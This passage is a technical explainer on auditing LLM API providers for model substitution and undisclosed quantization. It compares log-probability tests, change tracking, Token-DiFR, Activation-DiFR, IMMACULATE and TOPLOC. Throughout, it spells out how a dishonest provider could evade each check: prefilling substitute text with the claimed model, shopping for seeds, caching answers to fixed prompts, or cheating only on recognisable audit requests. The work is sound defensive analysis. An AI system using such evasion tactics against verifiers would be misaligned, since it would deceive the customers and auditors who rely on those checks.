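5. It accepts the provider if the test's p-value is at least 0.95.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the overall spread of two sets of numbers. For any value x, let F(x) be the fraction of the provider's numbers that are no larger than x, and G(x) the same fraction for the verifier's. The test finds the largest gap between them:

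D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

It then converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets were independent random samples from the same distribution.

Singh reports a test with 10,000 prompts on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with k = 10 and S = 40. Honest providers with an H100 or an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, had p-values above 0.999. An 8-bit floating-point (FP8) copy had a p-value of about 0.150, and the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family had one of about 0.006. Singh reports that the test completely separated honest from dishonest providers. This is a company's account of its own method, and it covers only one claimed model and two cheaper substitutes, with no provider trying to evade the check.

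Checking ten positions took 0.98 seconds. Singh counts the work as ten single-token computations, but the verifier must also process all the text before each position. If one of the ten is near the end of the answer, the verifier has to prefill almost the whole answer. The same pass can produce the distributions at the other positions with little extra computation, so a verifier could check far more than ten.

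### What the p-value means

The acceptance rule looks strange because statisticians normally reject a hypothesis when p is small. If the two sets were independent samples from the same model, p-values would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and requiring p to be above 0.95 would reject about 19 of every 20 honest providers.

The rule works because the sets are not independent. Each of the provider's numbers is paired with one in the verifier's set, for the same token after the same text, and in an honest run the two differ only by small numerical errors. F and G therefore almost coincide, so D is close to zero and p is close to 1. Because of this dependence, p does not give the false positive rate, and the cut-off of 0.95 does not mean that 5 percent of honest providers will fail. The verifier can learn the real rate only by testing many providers it knows to be honest.

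*LOGIC Methodology*, a document that accompanies the code, wrongly describes the p-value as the probability that both distributions come from the same source. It also uses different cut-offs. A value above 0.9 passes, one below 0.1 fails, and one between 0.1 and 0.3 is a likely failure. By these rules, the 8-bit copy's 0.150 is only a likely failure.

The p-value also depends on how many positions the verifier checks. If all the tokens overlap, 40 positions with k = 10 give 400 numbers on each side, and a p-value of 0.150 corresponds to a gap D of about 0.08. By the standard formula, the same gap gives quite different p-values with fewer positions:

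| Positions checked | Numbers on each side | p-value for D = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (Singh's experiment) | 400 | 0.15 |
| 20 (default in *LOGIC Methodology*) | 200 | about 0.54 |
| 10 (default in Singh's account) | 100 | about 0.90 |

With ten positions, the 8-bit copy would nearly pass, so a cut-off chosen for one number of positions may not work for another.

Pooling also discards information about which token each number belongs to. If a provider's list swapped the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "London", the sorted sets would be unchanged and D would still be zero. Quantization errors that raise some values and lower others can partly cancel in the same way. Singh also tracks the correlation between the paired values, which would reveal a large swap, but the stated acceptance rule uses only p. A verifier could instead average the absolute differences between the pairs and set a threshold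 from honest runs, as Karvonen and colleagues do for their scores.

### When the provider reports its own numbers

Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to a provider that processes the prompt with the claimed model and then decodes with a cheaper one. This holds if the log-probabilities the provider reports come from the cheaper model. But if the provider generates the text with the cheaper model and then runs the claimed model over it in a prefill pass, it can report the claimed model's genuine log-probabilities, which will match the verifier's at every position.

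As Singh describes it, LOGIC does not test whether the provider drew the returned tokens from the reported distribution. A pass therefore shows only that the provider could obtain the claimed model's log-probabilities for the text. The text itself could have come from another model, a person or a stored file.

The verifier can run the missing test mostly with data it already has. At temperature 0, every returned token should be the claimed model's most likely token, apart from near-ties. At temperature 1, the verifier can compare the average surprise (−ln p) of the returned tokens with the average that the distribution predicts. If the claimed model repeatedly gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its own choices will have an average surprise of 0.33. If a substitute chooses the less likely candidate half the time, the average rises to 1.20, even though the reported probabilities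 are correct. Ventor-QTest relies on the same comparison for its long sequences. If the verifier also knows the sampling seed, it can use Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR to check whether the claimed model would have chosen each token.

A verifier must check both that the tokens fit the reported probabilities and that those probabilities match the claimed model. A provider that runs a cheaper model and honestly reports that model's probabilities will pass the first check, because its tokens do come from the reported distribution. LOGIC is designed for the second check.

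A verifier with the model's weights does not need to rely on reported log-probabilities. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sees only the returned text and runs it through a local copy of the model to compute how likely each token was. The endpoint may ignore the requested temperature, which would make the text more or less predictable even if the model is unchanged. The method therefore adjusts for temperature before examining the tails of the likelihoods. *API-TAIL* also warns that an auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference deployment can mistake a legitimate choice of serving software for substitution. For this reason, it requires a false positive rate of at most 10 percent for every honest endpoint in the evaluation, and this must hold in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. This limit is suitable for deciding which endpoints to investigate.

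### Cai and colleagues' changed verdict

Cai and colleagues compared log-probability checks with four kinds of text-based test: classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing, questions asking the model to identify itself, benchmark scores, and two-sample tests such as the one based on maximum mean discrepancy. They considered providers that served quantized copies of the claimed model, sent randomly chosen requests to a substitute, or recognised benchmark questions and treated them differently.

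Each kind of text test is weak against at least one of these providers. A quantized copy has almost the same writing style as the original and usually gives the same name when asked which model it is. A provider can also instruct a different model to use that name. Quantization may change a benchmark score by less than the score's random error, and a provider that recognises the questions can send them to the claimed model. Two-sample tests are harder to fool in this way, but random mixing greatly increases the number of answers they need.

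In the abstract of their paper's first version, published in April 2025, Cai and colleagues wrote that log-probabilities offered stronger guarantees than text when available, but that access to them was limited. By the version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they had concluded that software-only methods were "fundamentally unreliable" and that log-probability methods were "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism in production environments". They also proposed and evaluated trusted hardware as a solution, after only discussing its potential in the first abstract.

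The main objection thus changed from access to reliability. A provider can solve an access problem by returning more data. Nondeterminism is harder to deal with, but it still allows some statistical comparisons. In Singh's test, switching from the claimed model to the 1-billion-parameter model changed the results far more than switching between an H100 and an RTX 4090.

The later verdict is most convincing for quantization at a commercial service whose hardware and software are unknown. Lower precision may then change the log-probabilities no more than a legitimate change of hardware or software would. Ventor-QTest's results point to the same difficulty, since all six outside services failed its test of averages and the test could not identify the cause. But the verdict is too strong if applied to every use of log-probabilities, because a verifier can also compare a service's current log-probabilities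 with its earlier ones.

### Tracking a service over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed how little data this requires. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output along with its log-probabilities. The values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the researchers repeat the request and average the log-probability of each token over two periods. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

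S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

When a token drops out of the returned list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. It then shuffles the requests between the two periods, as in the MMD test, to see how large S can get by chance.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some (trained them a little further on new examples), removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared log-probability tracking with the MMD test and with a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

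| Method | AUC | Tokens per test (input / output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For tracking, $0.14 covers one short request per hour, and each test combines 20 requests. Tracking's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, but tracking is far cheaper.

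Tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the MMD test only when half were. Tracking could even detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights by about as much as one ordinary step.

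These figures come from controlled conditions. The researchers mixed their requests with other traffic to reproduce the effects of batching, but a commercial service may also send successive requests to different GPUs. None of the altered models was a quantized copy or a complete substitute, so the experiment does not directly measure how well tracking detects either kind of fraud.

Chauvin and colleagues also sampled 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 samples with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a much stricter rule than they used in the laboratory. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' log-probabilities moved by 1.0 on average, which changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7. The survey was therefore designed to find large changes and could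 easily have missed a single fine-tuning step.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. The researchers asked some providers about changes noticed earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

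None of these changes proves fraud. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the researchers had no independent record of what the providers had done. At one provider, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Tracking also cannot detect a provider that was already serving a cheaper model at the first measurement and kept serving it, because nothing changes. To detect that, the verifier needs a trusted reference, and differences between honest setups could then again be mistaken for substitution.

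A provider can easily recognise a fixed prompt, so it could store the log-probabilities for "x" and return them after changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using longer prompts to counter this, though they cost more. A provider can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted requests for one.

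### Services that return log-probabilities

In Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 count, 710 of OpenRouter's 813 endpoints answered a test request, and 164 of those (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. These endpoints included all of xAI's available models, several from OpenAI, and many deployments of open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Fireworks and Azure returned five log-probabilities per position, xAI returned eight, and the other providers returned 20.

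For services that return no log-probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only output tokens. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Because of rounding, the same service may return either token even at a very low temperature, as happened with Feynman's birthplace in the Thinking Machines essay. A small change to the model can noticeably change how often each token appears. The auditor finds border inputs by trying thousands of short prompts a few times each, then repeats the useful ones at intervals. The researchers report that the test is about as accurate as the best log-probability methods and costs one-thirtieth as much as existing methods.

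Together AI had announced one of the changes they found. Chauvin explains in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who missed the notice could have kept using the old name without realising that the model had changed. Chauvin urges providers to announce all such changes and to return log-probabilities, at least for open-weight and less advanced models, where there is little risk that someone will use them to copy a secret model.

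Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format of a service's logits, without any reference model. To turn logits into log-probabilities, the software subtracts the same constant from all of them, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Log-probabilities of −0.490, −1.240 and −2.615 are therefore consistent with BF16 logits in that range, because the gaps between them are multiples of 0.125. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, search for a constant that turns all 20 reported values back into numbers that a given format can represent. With one request, they can distinguish 32-bit, 8-bit and two kinds of 16-bit numbers. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

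This check identifies the format of the logits, which may differ from that of the weights. A server can store a model's weights at 4 bits and still compute its logits at 16 or 32, so finding the expected logit format does not rule out quantization fraud.

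## Quantization fraud and checks on sampled tokens

To detect quantization fraud, a verifier has to distinguish the small errors that low-precision numbers cause in a model's output from the rounding differences between honest servers.

### How quantization introduces errors

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a limited set of levels. A 4-bit code can represent at most 16 levels, and an 8-bit code 256. A simple 4-bit scheme takes a group of weights, divides the largest absolute value by 7 to get a step size, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. The 8-bit version divides by 127, so its steps are much finer.

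Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. The 4-bit step is 0.10, and the stored codes are 7, −3, 1 and 0. The model then multiplies the weights by the activations 1, 2, 3 and −1 and adds the products:

| Precision | Weights the model uses | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.33, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.360 | none |
| 8 bits | 0.700, −0.331, 0.121, 0.039 | 0.364 | 0.004 |
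| 4 bits | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.400 | 0.040 |

One unusually large weight would increase the step size for its whole group and cause smaller weights to round to zero, so practical formats use small groups. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, has a separate 8-bit scale for every 16 values, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These scales bring the average to about 4.5 bits per weight.

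A provider can also quantize the KV cache or the activations. Quantizing the activations lets the GPU use faster low-precision arithmetic. The provider rounds the weights once, in advance, but has to round activations and cache entries during every request.

### Why the errors resemble honest noise

A substitute model's logits differ systematically from the claimed model's. Quantization, as Guo and colleagues point out, mostly adds scatter, pushing some logits up and others down. Legitimate changes of hardware and software also add scatter, so the verifier has to recognise when the amount of scatter is unusually large.

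*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) measured both effects as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Qwen3-8B, changing the kernels or splitting the model across more GPUs produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 over 768 tokens. For Mistral-7B, quantizing the weights produced 0.127 with 8-bit integers, 0.473 with 8-bit floating point (FP8) and 12.1 with 4-bit integers, over 256 tokens. Per token, the 8-bit integer copy diverged about twice as much as the honest runs, the FP8 copy about seven times as much and the 4-bit copy nearly 200 times as much. These ratios are rough because they compare two different models.

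A similar pattern appears in the answers themselves. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two models from Cloudflare that choose one answer from a fixed list. They counted how many of 2,400 answers changed:

| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of a 16-bit server | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Serving software, batch size or kernel, all at 16 bits | 6 to 10 | 13 to 16 |
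| 8-bit integer weights (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

For the larger model, new software changed 16 answers and 8-bit integers changed 25, a difference within statistical error. Quantized models' answers can also vary more from run to run. Restarting a server that ran the NVFP4 version changed 20 answers for the smaller model and up to 22 for the larger one. An auditor may therefore have to tolerate more variation from a service openly sold as 4-bit than from a 16-bit service.

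Most changes occurred where the model had been unsure. Clef-flash gave its best answer a probability below 0.7 on 16 percent of the questions in a larger set, but those questions accounted for 98 percent of the changes under FP8 and all of those under 8-bit integers. Ordinary text contains few such uncertain choices, which helps explain why text-based tests are unreliable for detecting quantization. Zhang, Zhang and Qin trained a simple classifier on short character sequences. It recognised 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3 70B almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the 8B model.

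### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, gets more information from each token by removing the randomness of sampling. It has six steps:

1. The client sends a prompt and a sampling seed, and the provider uses that seed to generate its answer.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the claimed model in one prefill pass, which gives the logits at every position.
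3. It regenerates the noise g from the seed and computes each token's noisy score, z = ℓ + T·g. It leaves out tokens that the claimed settings exclude. These settings usually include top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
4. It subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. This margin is zero if the provider returned the token that the verifier would have chosen.
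5. It caps large margins so that a few extreme values cannot dominate, and gives the maximum to any token that the settings exclude.
6. It averages the margins over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the verifier computes logits of 5.00 for "large" and 4.60 for "big", and the seed gives noise of 0.20 and 0.55. At temperature 1 the scores are 5.20 and 5.15, so the verifier expects "large". If a quantized copy computes logits of 4.95 and 4.66, its scores are 5.15 and 5.21, and it returns "big". The margin between the two tokens in the verifier's scores is 5.20 − 5.15 = 0.05. One such margin could easily come from rounding in an honest run, but a quantized copy produces more and larger margins.

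The client should choose the seed, because a provider that picked its own could try several until a short answer from a cheaper model appeared to match the verifier's choices. On Llama-3.1-8B, answers generated with the wrong seed still matched the verifier's choice at 76 percent of positions, because at many positions one token is far more likely than any other. If matches at different positions were independent, about one seed in 16 would reproduce a given ten-token answer.

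Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 chat prompts, using 16-bit weights and temperature 1. The honest runs used Nvidia A100 GPUs and newer H200s, with one or four GPUs per model. The dishonest or faulty runs used 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, the wrong seed or a deliberately broken sampler.

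For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Token-DiFR detected every deviation almost perfectly with at most a few thousand tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder. The table gives its AUC, counting only thresholds with at most 1 percent false positives:

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
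| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, and the differences between them hid it. When the verifier and provider used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

On 1 percent of tokens, the broken sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a similar bug that had stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts. Token-DiFR detected both versions of the simulated bug on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B the average margin missed the two-candidate version. Counting only the rarest, largest margins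 detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens. A verifier can calculate several such statistics from the same data with little extra computation.

A verifier without the seed can measure the average surprise of the returned tokens, but this check needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect quantization as Token-DiFR, which uses the seed. A provider can also evade the simpler check by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprise matches the original's. On Llama-3.1-8B, this made the simpler check little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

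The method still needs the model's weights, the provider's exact sampling procedure and a way to set the seed. Sampling at temperature 0 needs no seed, so a customer can already audit many open-weight services at that setting. However, a provider could evade the audit by running the claimed model only for temperature-0 requests. The researchers had not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, which would require a different calculation.

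A November 2025 audit covered five public services for Llama-3.1-8B, using temperature 0 and about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of a 16-bit model and SiliconFlow's were close to those of FP8, as both companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. Their scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that they had quantized the model.

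### Choosing a threshold and a sample size

A simplified version of Token-DiFR that only counts mismatched tokens shows how a verifier can set its threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 1 percent of tokens from honest runs differed from the verifier's, compared with 3 percent from the FP8 copy and 8 percent from the 4-bit copy.

If the verifier checks batches of 100 tokens and accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent, it needs at least five mismatches to flag a batch, because an honest provider has one on average and quite often two or three. At that threshold it catches about 90 percent of 4-bit batches but fewer than one in five FP8 batches, which average only three mismatches.

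To find a suitable sample size, let p₀ be the honest mismatch rate and p₁ the cheating rate. For n tokens, the standard deviation of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep both false positives and false negatives near 1 percent, the threshold should be about 2.33 standard deviations above p₀ and the same number below p₁. This gives

√n = 2.33 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)

With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,000 tokens. An honest provider averages 10 mismatches and an FP8 provider averages 30. If the verifier flags batches with 19 or more mismatches, it wrongly flags about 0.7 percent of honest batches and misses about 1.2 percent of FP8 batches. With 2,000 tokens and a threshold of 43, it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest batches and misses about 1 percent of FP8 batches.

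The calculation assumes that mismatches are independent, but a difficult passage may produce several at once. Tokens drawn from many answers are therefore more informative than the same number from one long answer.

It also assumes that the verifier knows the honest rate for the provider's hardware. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest provider using A100s differed from a verifier using an H200 on about 3 percent of tokens. An FP8 copy running on an H200 differed from the verifier just as often. The threshold of 19 would flag that honest provider almost every time. As with the text-based tests, the verifier needs matching hardware rather than a larger sample.

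Software can have an even larger effect. An honest copy of the same model run in Hugging Face's software matched the vLLM reference on only 95 percent of tokens. Its average margin, not counting excluded tokens, was slightly larger than the 4-bit copy's. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main honest group. Including them made it hard to detect an FP8 KV cache, but not 4-bit weights. One likely reason 4-bit weights stayed detectable is that the 4-bit copy returned excluded tokens almost five times as often as the Hugging Face version.

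### Activation-DiFR

A position where the provider and the verifier choose the same token gives Token-DiFR little information, even though the underlying activations differ there. In Song's tests on a very small Qwen model, simulated FP8 inside individual matrix multiplications produced errors more than 100 times larger than detection required.

Sending all the activations would be impractical, since a model typically has at least 4,096 of them per token in each layer. Activation-DiFR compresses them. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate a random matrix P that turns the long activation vector a into a short one with, for example, eight numbers. The provider sends f = Pa. The verifier computes its own activations â from the same text and measures the distance

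d = ‖f − Pâ‖

This works because random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The small numerical differences between honest runs produce a small d, and quantization produces a larger one.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights essentially perfectly at a false positive rate of at most 1 percent. Detecting an FP8 KV cache took 16 tokens, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR. For reliable detection of the FP8 cache, the provider had to send about 0.3 bytes per token when both it and the verifier used H200s, but about 7 bytes per token when the provider used an A100.

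The provider has to modify its software to produce this evidence, and Activation-DiFR does not check how the provider chose the tokens. In tests limited to 1 percent false positives, it was no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or a wrong temperature. A provider could also defeat it by generating the tokens with a cheaper model, then running the promised model over them (prefill) to produce the evidence. Doing this with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3-70B would require both sets of weights, 175 GB instead of 140 GB, which removes the memory savings unless a few machines produce the evidence for many others. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods when the highest confidence is needed.

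### IMMACULATE

Both DiFR methods require the verifier to have the weights. Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for closed models. The provider checks itself in a protected environment, and the auditor learns how far the logits were from a high-precision calculation without seeing the weights. An audit works as follows:

1. Before serving the model, the provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision weights.
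2. While answering each request, it records the logits behind every token choice and, in a mixture-of-experts model, every choice of experts. It returns a commitment to these records with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's. After receiving an answer, it identifies itself and demands a proof.
4. The provider recomputes the request with 32-bit numbers inside an Intel TDX enclave, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The recomputation follows the tokens and experts of the original run, so one near-tie cannot send it in another direction.
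5. At every step, the enclave measures the total variation distance between the recorded probabilities and the recomputed ones, and reports the distribution of these distances.
6. The auditor flags the request if the share of distances above a limit t₁ exceeds a second limit t₂.

Large distances are rare in honest runs. The table shows the share of steps with a distance above 0.1, across questions on mathematics and general knowledge:

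| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit run | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (8B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (14B) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

To choose the limits, the provider runs both the honest and the quantized model on a set of trial prompts in the protected environment. For each t₁, the auditor finds the highest t₂ that still catches at least 5 percent of the quantized model's answers, then selects the pair with the fewest false positives. On new requests, the resulting test caught only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of FP8 answers, depending on the model and type of question, but 42 to 99 percent of answers from smaller models.

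Guo and colleagues estimate that the test flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000. This is the least certain number in their guarantee. They had only a few thousand honest requests, none of which the test flagged, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the largest observed values.

The guarantee assumes 3,000 audits a day. With one false positive per 100,000 requests, an auditor who flagged a provider after a single suspicious answer would falsely accuse an honest provider on about 3 percent of days. The auditor therefore waits for four suspicious answers in a day, which reduces the risk to less than one in ten million. If a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test catches 1 percent of the cheating answers, the auditor has about a 35 percent chance of reaching four each day. The provider's chance of escaping detection for 30 days is about two in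 a million.

This protection weakens quickly as cheating becomes rarer. Under the same rule, a provider that cheats on 1 percent of requests has about a 0.03 percent chance of being caught on a given day, and a less than 1 percent chance over a month. Guo and colleagues exclude such rare cheating from their threat model.

They also argue that a rational provider cannot benefit from inventing logits closer to the claimed model's, because doing so would require a better approximation of that model, which the provider could then use to write the answer. The argument depends on the provider already using the best approximation it can afford and being unable to recognise audits. The provider also draws its own sampling seed, so seed-shopping may be possible on very short answers.

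Recording the extra data reduced throughput by 1 percent or less, but recomputing an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it on GPUs. At the lower figure, 3,000 daily audits take as much processing time as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That would add little to the load of a service that handles billions of requests a day, but a service that handles 100,000 would spend 12 times as much processing time on audits as on answering requests.

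### How much quality customers lose

Recent tests found little or no average loss from 8-bit versions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares FP8 and 16-bit versions on 32 benchmarks. The FP8 version did better on 17 and worse on 15, and averaged 0.06 percentage points higher. It also produced 2,135 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous users on one GPU, against 1,165 at 16 bits, so a provider has a strong incentive to use FP8 even if it has promised 16-bit.

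Losses at 4 bits are larger and depend on the task. A review, *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), found that 4-bit integer weights lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by up to about four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K in a test of 200 questions from each. A provider that tested only general knowledge could underestimate the loss in mathematics performance.

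An 8-bit KV cache can further reduce the accuracy of models with 4-bit weights. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), adding one changed the share of original accuracy retained by 0.3 points or less with three quantization methods, and lowered it by 1.4 and 1.7 points with two others.

Average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland put 31,275 questions to each version of the two Cloudflare models:

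| Model and format | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers changed | Became wrong | Became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, 8-bit integers | 0.00 | 183 | 83 | 82 |
| Clef-flash, FP8 | −0.20 | 374 | 193 | 129 |
| Clef-flash, Q4_K_M | −0.36 | 1,108 | 527 | 413 |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | −0.95 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 |
| Clef, 8-bit integers | −0.07 | 264 | 126 | 104 |
| Clef, FP8 | −0.11 | 520 | 241 | 208 |
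| Clef, Q4_K_M | −0.02 | 1,000 | 436 | 430 |
| Clef, NVFP4 | −0.65 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 |

The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. With Q4_K_M, the larger model gave only six fewer correct answers in total, even though 436 answers that had been correct became wrong. A customer who cares about average quality might accept that version, but one who has tested a product on particular cases would have to repeat those tests.

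*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports much larger losses on live services for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Six services labelled FP8, "Turbo" or "Fast" averaged 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another than 13 services the researchers treated as full precision. The comparison does not isolate quantization, because commercial services can differ in many other settings. The 16-bit reference is also questionable, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives a 4-bit format, MXFP4, as the model's native precision.

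### When the provider promised no precision

Many providers advertise a model by name without stating its precision. Wu and colleagues distinguish honest operational differences, such as different kernels or batching, from undisclosed quantization, where the provider serves a lower-precision version without saying so. *Token Arena* similarly accepts quantization disclosed in the product name but penalises noticeably different output under the same name without notice on the price page.

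A natural default is the version the model's developer released, which is not always 16-bit. A.X K2's developers trained it in FP8, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses that version as the baseline for NVFP4, which scored 0.76 points lower on average. Serving A.X K2 in FP8 is therefore faithful to the original, as is serving gpt-oss in MXFP4. A verifier that assumed every model should run at 16 bits could wrongly accuse providers of either model.

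Even a stated number of bits may not fully specify a model's precision. The official NVFP4 version of Beam uses 4-bit numbers only in its experts and keeps attention and several other parts at 16 bits, so another provider's "4-bit Beam" could use 4-bit numbers in more of the model and be considerably cheaper to run. A provider could also truthfully advertise 16-bit weights and still use an 8-bit KV cache. A provider would make its offer clear by specifying the exact release and the precision of the weights, activations and cache.

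Without such a specification, a verifier has to decide how much deviation to allow. Karvonen and colleagues suggest running the reference model with an FP8 KV cache, accepting deviations up to the size this produces, and treating larger ones as faults. A customer who adopts that threshold has in effect agreed to an 8-bit cache, and should tell the provider so before the audit.

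## Activation fingerprints

A returned token carries little information about the computation behind it. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and usually far fewer because most positions have only a few plausible continuations. Before choosing the token, Llama-3.1-8B computes a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model computes every logit from this hidden state, so a change in any layer that affects the probabilities must also change some of these numbers.

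Activations can also distinguish models that give the same answer. Two models may both continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" almost every time, but if they were trained separately, there is no reason to expect their activations to match.

The difficulty is the amount of data. At 8,192 bytes per token, a 500-token answer would need about 4 MB of evidence for about 2 KB of text. Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection. TOPLOC keeps only the largest values, and SVIP passes the activations through a trained network.

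### How TOPLOC works

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a method from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers contributed by outsiders. TOPLOC is a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single bit of its input changes, so honest runs would fail because of rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure is:

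1. As the model generates, the provider's software copies the last layer's hidden states. After every 32 new tokens it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
2. It selects the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values and notes the position of each.
3. It encodes the positions and values together as a polynomial and sends the result, which takes up 258 bytes.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
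5. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions, which recovers the provider's values, and compares them with its own.
6. It accepts the answer if the differences stay within fixed thresholds.

Large activations suit this purpose because rounding changes them by a relatively small fraction. A small activation often results from large positive and negative terms nearly cancelling, so rounding errors in those terms can change it a great deal.

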